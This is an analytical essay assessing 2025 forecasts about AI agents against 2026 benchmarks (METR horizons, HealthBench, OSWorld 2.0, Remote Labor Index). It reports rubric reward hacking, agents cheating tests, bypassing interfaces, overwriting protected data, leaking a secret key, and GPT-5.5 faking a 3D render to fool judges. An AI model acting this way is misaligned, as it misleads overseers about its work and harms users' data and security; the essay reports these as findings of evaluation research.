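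These measurements also show no clear sign of the jumps that Schulman thought possible. Opus 4.6 scored much higher than earlier models, but the interval around its score is too wide to tell a jump from noise.

### Shorter horizons on real work

AI agents look much less capable when the companies that build them measure them on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. In a like-for-like comparison, the extrapolated horizons are still 33 and 41 times too long.

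Naam probably overstates the case a little. An 80% horizon is a harsh test for real work because some tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete with only the information in the request. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's agents are well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's.

OpenAI's agents can handle much longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work must therefore be around two hours, ten times the 80% horizon that follows from Naam's figures. If the agents failed at a constant rate, as in the table of steps, the ratio would be only about three. It is probably larger because success depends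 heavily on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, the programs that run a finished model.

At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that completed software projects that would take a person months or years. In one, Claude worked almost entirely by itself to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Although these projects are huge, the agent can run its program at every stage and see whether it works.

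In 2026, the longest tasks AI agents could do were 12 minutes, two hours, a week or several months long, depending on the work and how often they had to succeed. Douglas's explanation from May 2025 fits this range much better than the one about nines of reliability. Agents went from hours to months on work with a good feedback loop, and stayed at minutes or hours on work that often lacked one.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim can be accurate for the same reason. OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction.

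The models did worse on the new tests that needed judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The junior engineer's day

Douglas predicted that by May 2026 at the latest, software agents would be able to do nearly a full day of a junior engineer's work, and he invited Patel to hold him to it. He also described this as about two hours of "quite competent, independent work". The two descriptions match only if a junior engineer's day amounts to about two hours of competent work, which may have been what Douglas meant.

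He clearly meets the easier version. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours before the end of 2025, and even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours. He also has a good case for meeting the harder version. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, as junior engineers often are, but who have several years' experience. A junior would presumably take longer on the same tasks, so a 12-hour horizon on METR's scale may correspond to more than 12 hours of a junior's work.

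The main argument against Douglas is that these tasks are clean and agents succeed at them only 50% of the time. A company can rerun the agent when tests catch the failures, but otherwise an experienced engineer has to read everything it produces. In the OpenAI figures, published six months after his deadline, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. That isn't quite a fair test, because a junior engineer would fail at many of OpenAI's research tasks too.

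The forecast was therefore right about well-specified programming work, including the timing. It was too optimistic if it meant that a manager could give an agent whatever a junior engineer would have done that day. Bricken agreed with the forecast when Douglas made it, but added a caveat that has proved more accurate. He said the distribution was "pretty wonky", since agents could already save someone a whole day on routine website code.

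### Tasks completed and value produced

Even an agent that completes a day's tasks may not produce a day's worth of value. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which people had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. But the task had a single number to improve, and the participants didn't have to decide whether it was worth improving.

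In September, OpenAI drew a similar distinction about its own researchers. They were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company thought the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Counts of code changes can also mislead, since developers may split the same work into smaller changes or make changes of little value.

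A bottleneck can cancel most of a gain in coding speed without anything being wrong with the code. Suppose that writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a software release, that AI makes this part v times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ v)

As an invented example, if coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it three times as fast, releases rise by only about 36%. Even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise them by only about 67%. To get much more, it would also have to take over the other 60%, such as deciding what to build, agreeing on it with other people and reviewing the result, most of which unit tests can't check.

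## Whether skill spreads to work that is hard to check

In May 2025, Patel asked for public evidence that RL on maths and code carries over to other fields. He wondered whether the labs were instead betting that models had become clever enough to judge work in those fields.

People often confuse skill transferring to unmarked work with finding a way to mark that work. Patel was mainly asking about transfer, such as whether a model that practises maths gets better at drafting contracts without anyone marking a contract. Douglas replied with an example of marking, a medical test that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

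### How HealthBench marks an answer

The test, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. Liu and Liu (2025) report in *Dissecting HealthBench* that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 marking criteria for these conversations. Each conversation's list of criteria is called a rubric. The median rubric has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test.

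Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). Another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each criterion applies to the answer. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

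In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a clinician asking about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The answer came from a medical assistant that their company sells, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

| Criterion | Value | Applies? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
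| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer scores −3 out of 25 points, or −12%. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 points, or 68%. The overall score is the average across all conversations, and the official procedure replaces a negative score with zero only after averaging, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), so a dangerous answer can cancel out part of a good one.

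OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on a medical benchmark, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. o3 also beat doctors' written answers, though OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. Liu and Liu add that most of the benchmark's conversations are synthetic. GPT-4.1 seems to mark answers reasonably well. Agnoli and colleagues compared its marks with physicians' marks on 3,000 examples and found an agreement score of 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681.

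Douglas was therefore right that models could do well on HealthBench and could also mark the answers. But neither shows that skill transfers from maths or code. o3 had much more RL training than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published what it trained them on. To show transfer, someone would have to train a model by RL on maths and code alone and compare its HealthBench scores before and after.

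One hint published by OpenAI comes from its open model gpt-oss-120b, which lets users choose how long it reasons before answering. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), moving from the lowest setting to the highest raises the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 56% to 96%, but its HealthBench score only from 53% to 58%. This compares settings of one finished model, so it doesn't test the effect of training. Still, if RL on maths mainly teaches a model to reason for longer, longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much in a conversation about health.

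### Why marking can be easier than doing

A model can sometimes judge work that it couldn't have produced, just as many people who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. Douglas told Patel that teaching models taste depends on this gap. In programming, for example, it's easier to notice that a model has created a huge number of unnecessary files than to write a good solution. Even a mediocre judge can help train a good model when the gap is wide, but without a gap the judge is no more reliable than the model it is judging.

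The judge must also be able to tell bad work from slightly better work. Patel asked whether it mattered more to distinguish a great biography from a prize-winning one, or a mediocre book from a decent one. Douglas thought the lower end mattered more at the beginning. He pointed out that researchers had used one maths test for years because its problems came in five levels of difficulty, starting with fairly easy ones. If a judge scores every draft of a novel zero because none is a masterpiece, the model learns nothing, just as it learns nothing from eight failed attempts at a maths problem.

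Douglas's rule of thumb was that models can probably apply any criterion that "an everyday person off the street" could apply. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) provides good evidence for this. In that study, a small OpenAI model agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. The model had the correct facts from the patient's record, so a careful layperson could probably have applied the rubric too.

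Models may do somewhat better than the rule implies. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 partly because their human coders had no clinical training, and the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

But most of the expertise in HealthBench went into writing the rubric. Physicians decided what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 only has to check whether a response includes it. A claims department could do the same if its best people can write down what they look for.

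Taste is hard to teach because people often can't write it down. Douglas said a friend at another company had tried to teach models to write, but had trouble finding human writers who had taste and didn't encourage "slop", the bland, padded prose that people associate with chatbots. The project worked to some degree, partly because the friend had fewer people give feedback. This is mildly encouraging because hiring a few good judges costs less than hiring many bad ones, but someone with taste still has to choose them.

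### Training a model on a rubric

To train on a rubric, developers replace the 1 or 0 in the training step with the rubric score. As with partial credit for programs, the model can then learn even if none of its answers is perfect. But it can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as DeepSeek found.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how bad reward hacking gets. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and a stronger model in others. Three of the best available models then checked the judges' decisions.

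Before training, the GPT-4o-mini judge gave undeserved credit on about 10% of the medical criteria. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the credits that the model had just started to earn, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

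Developers can fix much of this by using a better judge, but that doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much more long-winded.

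About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with a bad one, which is almost impossible. HealthBench is better balanced, with about 76% of its weight on including things. These results come from small models trained once in each setting, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models, which have biases.

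Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Health-SCORE*. They reduced part of HealthBench to 29 general principles, such as not inventing laboratory results, and had a model pick the relevant ones for each conversation. Training on these worked about as well as training on rubrics that people had written for each conversation. Building checks for a new field would then take much less work, because experts could write one set of principles instead of thousands of rubrics. But Yang and colleagues also scored their models with rubrics, so their tests might well have missed the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

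Medicine also shows how much work a field can take. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026, and that OpenAI turned their feedback into rubrics and other criteria. OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physician-written ones. This is better evidence than a rubric score because the panel judged qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness themselves. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL, but it suggests that a company can make a model very good at work that has no single right answer with enough expert effort.

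### A Nobel Prize or a Pulitzer

Douglas and Patel had discussed over dinner whether AI would first win a Nobel Prize or write a Pulitzer-winning novel. Douglas thought the Nobel was more likely because that work has "more layers of verifiability". A chemist looking for a drug can simulate a molecule, make it, measure what it does and ask another laboratory to repeat the measurement. Each step can produce a score to train on. A novelist might not know whether the third chapter works until the book is finished, and even then readers may disagree.

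A rubric for novels could check that the characters' ages are consistent and that the plot threads come together, but many dull novels would pass. If training on such a rubric went as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, the model would write very long novels that had all the elements of a good novel without necessarily being good.

The famous mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 fit Douglas's prediction, since a computer can check a proof. But a Nobel Prize also depends on choosing a problem that matters, and scientists can take decades to agree on which problems do. Douglas allowed for this by including work in which the AI was "strongly assisting". Bricken knew of at least two people who had used language models to write long books, and thought both were very good at prompting. This shows that people can supply taste when a model lacks it. Working this way is useful, but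 it is a poor basis for automating jobs because it still needs a person's judgment.

Most office work falls somewhere between the two prizes in how easily it can be checked. Someone can check the figures in a monthly report against the accounts, but only its readers can judge whether it told them what they needed to know.

### What transfers from maths and code

Researchers can test claims like McGrew's, that maths helps with legal reasoning, by training a model with RL in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others. The results so far are mixed.

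*Breaking Barriers* (2025) has the clearest negative result. RL on maths made the model better at maths but 0.3% worse at everything else after the first 100 steps, and the gap grew as training continued. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that the effect depends on the field. Maths training raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9% to 21–24%, but made it worse at programming.

Other studies found that skill spread further than expected. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, even though it never got very good at the games. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), further training on logic puzzles alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ceiling on a set of very hard maths problems from 16% to 36%. Standard RL contributed only six of those 20 percentage points,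 while seven came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated worked puzzle solutions.

How developers train the model also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at maths, and found that some, but not all, were also better at other things. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives some evidence that RL transfers better than imitation. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on school maths problems. Imitating examples left its score at about 82%, and RL then raised it to 88%. But both tasks are maths, so this result only shows transfer between closely related skills.

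The most useful study for the podcast case is probably *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which covered six fields. Models got noticeably better at maths, programming and science when they trained on other fields, but improved much less at logic, simulation and questions about tables of data unless they trained on those directly. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, which includes less material on these three fields. If so, transfer mostly helps a model use what it already knows, which fits the evidence that RL often makes existing abilities more reliable. This is a problem for automating office work, because office workers spend a lot of time on tables of data and seldom publish the results.

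*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers a plausible account of what spreads. In experiments with artificial tasks, models carried a general tendency to work through a problem's structure from one field to another, but they still needed practice in each field to do the steps accurately. By analogy, a model trained on maths might learn to break a contract dispute into separate questions without getting better at answering them as courts usually do.

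Nearly all of these experiments use small models and measure transfer from one checkable field to another. There is hardly any direct evidence about transfer to work that is hard to check, partly because researchers need a trustworthy judge to measure it, and if they had one they could use at scale, they could train on the work itself. Experts can't mark the millions of answers needed for training, but they can mark a few hundred for an experiment. For example, OpenAI's panel of physicians could compare a model's answers before and after RL on maths alone.

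### GPT-2 and the interpretability agent

Douglas had two further reasons to expect transfer. The first was a comparison with GPT-2, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each job. By GPT-4, a single large model trained on a wide variety of text could beat smaller specialised models at their own tasks. Douglas told Patel that RL was going through "pretty much the same story", and that generalisation would soon become extremely obvious.

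The analogy predicts that a model will get better at a field it has never trained on as developers train it on more of the other fields. If the analogy holds fully, the general model should eventually beat a smaller one that specialises in that field. The negative results from training on maths alone don't contradict this prediction, since Douglas expects narrow training to produce uneven models. The study of six fields gives the analogy some support, because training on all six together worked at least as well as training on each separately. But the model had trained on all six, so the result shows that one model can learn several fields without much interference, not that it can do well in a field it hasn't trained on.

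One weakness of the analogy is that developers have to build the variety for RL themselves, whereas GPT-4's developers got much of theirs from the web, where people had already written letters, recipes and legal arguments. Developers naturally build the easiest checks first, so a model could practise on thousands of kinds of task and still get very little practice at anything requiring taste.

A year after Douglas's prediction, OpenAI was still doing much of this work field by field. Dubois said in May 2026 that the company had applied methods developed for checkable answers to the messy real world. In The Transcript Desk's version of the interview, he also said that separate teams work on particular uses and that his own team combines their improvements so that the final model doesn't feel too "spiky". That sounds more like building new checks than like skill spreading by itself, though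 his team also works on general abilities such as following instructions.

Douglas's other reason was an agent that Bricken had built at Anthropic. One team had given a model a hidden flaw and challenged other teams to find it within three days. The team had trained the model on fake news articles reporting that AI models have 52 bad habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the model had begun to behave that way. One group of interpretability researchers found the flaw in 90 minutes. Bricken then gave a version of Claude the same instructions and tools, including one that listed the concepts most active inside the flawed model.

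Claude also found the flaw. It came across a concept related to chocolate, asked the flawed model what to put in tomato soup, and got the answer "chocolate". It then made up a new article saying that AI models love giving financial advice, and the flawed model began offering financial advice to someone who had asked about volcanoes. Douglas pointed out that nobody had used RL to train Claude for this job, which requires programming, an understanding of language and something like the scientific method.

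This is an impressive result and much closer to a real job than a maths exam. But to count as evidence of transfer from RL, it would need a comparison with a version of Claude that had the same pre-training and tools but little or no RL. Pre-training might have supplied most of what the agent needed, since researchers have published a lot about looking inside language models. Anthropic would also have to test the agent on many different flaws, because a single one might happen to suit it.

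Douglas described the job as a mixture of fields, and Claude's developers had certainly trained it on at least one of them, programming. The hidden flaw was also a definite fact that the other team could confirm. So the agent is evidence that a model can combine its skills to do an unfamiliar job, but it is only weak evidence about how well a model would do work where nobody knows the right answer.

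### Sutskever's objection

In November 2025, six months after Douglas and Bricken's interview, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy, and he suspected that RL or the choice of training data might be partly to blame. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career, he said, because their ability is more general. Sutskever also has a stake in the question, since he now runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is working on what he thinks is missing.

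The transfer studies mostly support him. A person who got much better at maths would rarely get worse at programming as a result.

Bricken had already partly answered Patel by arguing that people don't generalise as well as they think. He said that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would want to watch a demonstration. He also expected larger models to generalise better. Small models use separate neurons for different languages, while larger models share more neurons between languages to represent the same idea. Bricken estimated that the human brain has 30 to 300 trillion synapses, compared with about 2 trillion parameters in a very large model, though he admitted he didn't know how to convert between the two. The language finding is a good reason to expect larger models to learn more general ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas will spread from maths to office work during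 RL.

A better reply is to accept most of the objection, since Douglas hadn't claimed that models learn as fast as people. An employer needn't care whether a worker needed 100 hours of practice or 10,000 if somebody else paid for the practice. Patel himself had pointed out that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill across every copy of the model. If a skill costs $5 million to teach and 50,000 copies use it, that is $100 per copy. OpenAI's progress in medicine suggests that such teaching can work even where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

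This reply works only in fields where many copies of a model do similar work and someone can say what good work looks like. Medicine meets both conditions. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, which is enough to justify paying physicians to review answers. But a firm's unusual way of giving discounts might matter to only three clerks, so no AI company will hire experts to write a rubric for it.

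## Computer use and office work as a test

Most office work happens in email, spreadsheets and old claims or accounts systems. An AI agent could take over much more of this work if it could operate the software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. AI companies call this computer use. Douglas and Bricken made several dated forecasts about it in their May 2025 interview, and as of December 2026 the dates have arrived or are a few weeks away.

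### Is computer use only harder to score?

Douglas told Patel that agents were a little worse at computer use than he had expected, but he called this a temporary lapse. He thought computer use differed from programming only in being slightly harder to score, because models can take in a screenshot as tokens, draw boxes around the things in it, and reason about difficult ideas.

He blamed the lag mainly on priorities. Coding was very valuable and easier to improve, so it made sense for a lab to assign its next researcher to it. Researchers also like to work on the kinds of intelligence they admire. They are impressed when a model beats them at a maths exam, but "who cares" if it beats them at Excel. This explanation is believable but convenient, because a lab can attribute almost any weakness to not having tried yet.

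Patel offered a less comfortable comparison with a 2007 paper that Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google had told him about. It described an n-gram language model trained on two trillion tokens. Such a model predicts the next word from how often words followed one another in its training text. The paper was farsighted in hindsight, but language models still needed new techniques, different data and far more computing power. Patel asked why the clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 weren't at the same early stage.

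Patel gave more specific reasons for doubt in an essay the following month. Pre-training had worked because the internet supplied a huge amount of text, but there was no comparable record of people using software. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Agents also have to process images, which takes more computation, although Douglas had already told him that this was "not that bad". Getting from GPT-4 to o1 had taken two years, even though training a model on checkable maths and code looks simple in retrospect, and Patel expected computer use to be much messier.

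He also considered how he might be wrong. Models might already learn a lot from text about how software works, and models that are good at programming might build millions of interfaces to practice on.

By then Patel was comparing computer use to GPT-2 rather than to the 2007 model, which would move the arrival of useful agents from around 2040 to around 2029. ChatGPT came fifteen years after the 2007 model, while GPT-4 came only four years after GPT-2.

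### The forecasts and their conditions

Patel pressed his guests for specific tasks and dates, and got these answers:

| By | What a model would do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, some of which require selecting a particular photo | None ("Totally") |
| May 2026 | Book flights | None |
| May 2026 | Click through tax software, fill in the boxes and search the user's email | It might well miss something |
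| End of 2026 | Reliably fill in receipts for company expense reports | None ("Absolutely") |
| End of 2026 | Tell the user what it is unsure of | "Somewhat tricky" to do all the time |
| End of 2026 | Reliably prepare a whole tax return | Only "if someone cares about it" |

Patel had a point when he complained that the tax answer was "not a real prediction". If no model can do taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough.

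Patel's June essay leaves this condition out. In his summary, the two researchers expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would collect the receipts, request missing invoices, ask about doubtful cases and file the return. Douglas had agreed that an AI could collect the receipts and ask the questions, but not that it could do the whole return. The summary is easier to test than what Douglas said, but it would be unfair to judge his prediction by it.

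Patel forecast a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes, from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That is harder than doing an ordinary personal return, and Douglas never gave an unconditional date for either task, so the two men disagreed less than the essay suggests.

### Two minutes and two hours

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld. An agent gets a real desktop and a task such as changing a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result. The typical task takes a person about two minutes. On the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks by June 2026. People completed 72.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, and an agent system from Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%.

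OSWorld looks solved, so *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets a harder test. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents have to use imitation email, banking and business websites, and the situation sometimes changes while they work. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but completes the task only if it passes them all.

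The best agent in June was Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% in partial credit. By December, Claude Opus 5 led the table in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, at 44.3% and 77.7%. Part of that rise may come from changes to the test, since Steel.dev, which collects such results, warns that the August release changed some tasks and their grading. The table also lists Opus 5 at 31.4% with what look like the same settings. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is therefore somewhere between 11 and 24 percentage points, which is fast even at the low end.

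Company figures are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% partial credit and completed 41.7% of tasks, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% partial credit on the tasks that don't need the internet, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

Partial credit is useful to researchers, but an employer should care more about whether the task gets finished. The best result implies that Opus 5 earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. A payment form that is 60% right may be worse than a blank one, because somebody has to find the mistakes.

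An agent with an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about one task in a thousand. Opus 5 completed 44%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Checkpoints within a task depend on one another, which explains some of this concentration. But the pattern again fits Douglas's view that agents lack something that certain tasks require better than it fits Bricken's emphasis on reliability.

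### What the agents got wrong

In the June tests, agents could generally click the right things and write working code, although Patel's concerns about data suggest that they would struggle with the screen itself. They mostly had trouble because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

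In one task, an accountant's agent had to fill in a purchase order while the manager posted rule changes in a chat channel. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval. Patel's objection about interruptions and changing requirements turned out to be one of his better ones.

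Agents also avoid the screen when they can. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to software. This supports Douglas, though maybe not as he intended, because an agent that is good at programming can turn much of computer use into programming. It also means skill with the mouse matters less than either man assumed, and it creates new risks. In about a third of runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see. In one task, an agent published a software project with a secret access key still in it.

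Douglas was too optimistic in calling computer use only "slightly" harder to score. *OSWorld 2.0* required building 31 websites for 108 tasks. Two people worked through each task to check it, and coding agents looked for ways to cheat. Even so, an agent passed a test of the browser's dinosaur game by writing a script to play it. A lab can do this much work for 108 tasks, but training needs far more tasks.

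### Photographs, bookings and receipts

The Photoshop forecast was probably right. OSWorld includes tasks in GIMP, a free program much like Photoshop, and applying three effects in a row is closer to its two-minute tasks than to the long ones. Opus 4.7 completed only 13% of the 30 tasks in the newer test that involve serious editing of images, video, sound or 3D models, and GPT-5.5 completed only 7%, but Douglas hadn't predicted that a model could replace a video editor.

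It is less clear whether flight booking was "totally solved" by May 2026. In the most similar task, an agent must reserve a suite at a Paris hotel while an advertisement moves around the screen. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but by then the button has moved. One agent kept missing it, but Opus 4.7 got past it in one run and reached the checkout. Bricken had warned that the internet is "kind of a hostile place" for agents, even though an early version of Claude had planned a camping trip for him perfectly well. An agent could probably book most flights by the deadline, but that doesn't mean it could reliably use websites that try to distract their customers.

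The best test of the receipts forecast is a reimbursement claim in *OSWorld 2.0*. A researcher who attended a conference and gave a talk wants to be reimbursed. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy, find receipts in the inbox, compare them with bank charges, and enter everything in an expense system. One hotel receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total. The researcher's employee number appears only in an old report.

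An agent worked on this task for 493 steps and submitted a claim with five expense lines and three supporting documents. It scored 0.76. It used the wrong location for the daily allowance and left out some images of the evidence. A colleague in accounts could fix these mistakes in minutes, but the claim was incorrect as submitted.

This run was from June, and Douglas's deadline was the end of the year. Newer models complete about twice as many of the long tasks, and expensing an ordinary lunch is much easier than expensing two foreign trips, so agents can very likely handle simple expense reports by now. "Reliably" still seems too strong for complicated reports, since the best agent fails more than half of the tasks in the test.

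Models have improved at saying when they are unsure. In a task about a student visa form, Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's financial certificate showed too little money, asked about it, checked the corrected certificate and then submitted the form. Weaker models submitted incomplete applications. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and keeps working on other parts of the task while it waits. But only six of the 108 tasks test this ability, and in June the best models fully completed one of the six. Douglas was sensible to hedge that this would be tricky to do all the time.

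OpenAI also offers Astra to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers for chores such as filling in forms and organising calendars. These are the personal errands that Douglas and Patel had hoped to hand over. However, the company's demonstrations are edited excerpts, and customers can't learn from a list of tasks an agent can do how often it does them correctly.

### Would Douglas have to lengthen his timeline?

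Patel asked what it would mean if there weren't even "weakly robust" computer-use agents by May 2026. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised. He would take it as a sign that something about computer use was strangely difficult, and he would expect AGI to take longer.

He allowed one exception. If agents had become dramatically better at software engineering while computer use "still sucks", he might conclude that the labs had concentrated on software. He didn't expect this, because he thought computer use was valuable enough that people would work on it.

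By May 2026, agents did better than people on short computer tasks, so they were at least weakly robust and Douglas has no need to lengthen his timeline. But the gap he described did appear. By late 2026, a model could succeed around half the time on software tasks that take a person about a working week, while the best result on 1.6-hour computer tasks was 44%. The two tests are scored differently, so the comparison is very rough, but it suggests that models could handle software tasks about 25 times as long as the computer tasks.

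Neglect can explain some of that. OpenAI now advertises computer use near the top of its announcements, and scores have risen quickly. It also says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, which is what Douglas meant by somebody caring. But scores would also rise if computer use were a harder problem that labs were steadily solving. The exception would be more convincing if Douglas had said in advance how much effort would count as enough.

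Patel's 2007 analogy looks wrong, since in under two years agents have gone from poor demonstrations to completing a substantial share of hour-long tasks. His GPT-2 analogy fits much better. It allowed for demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 that were impressive but not dependable enough for a week-long project, which describes the present state of computer use quite well.

### Tests on paid work

Douglas wanted governments to break their economies into measurable tasks and track how well AI did on them. He pointed out that taxes had no equivalent of the tests programmers use. Companies and researchers have since built several tests of paid work, though they measure very different things.

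OpenAI's GDPval tests models on producing the kinds of documents and other files that professionals make in their jobs. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, runs its own version, in which two models do the same task and another model chooses the better result. Winners gain points on an Elo scale, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are effectively tied, since a ten-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51% of the time.

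An Elo rating ranks the models against one another, so it doesn't measure whether an employer would accept the work. All the models could improve together without their ratings changing, and even the top-rated model's work could be unacceptable. The ratings are also hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September.

The Remote Labor Index is a much tougher test. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

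When Mazeika and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The top score had risen more than sixfold in under a year, but Fable 5 still fell short on about five out of six projects.

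The projects include jewellery design, architecture, animation and music, so the index is a better guide to freelance creative work than to office work such as processing insurance claims. Some of the AI work was surprisingly deceptive. When asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 made a crude model and produced an attractive picture separately with an image generator.

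An AI judge would often miss this. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges, and gave Opus 4.8 more than double its score from human judges. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which requires the computer skills that agents lack. If developers need an AI to mark the results when they train models on office work, weak computer use makes the marking unreliable as well as the work.

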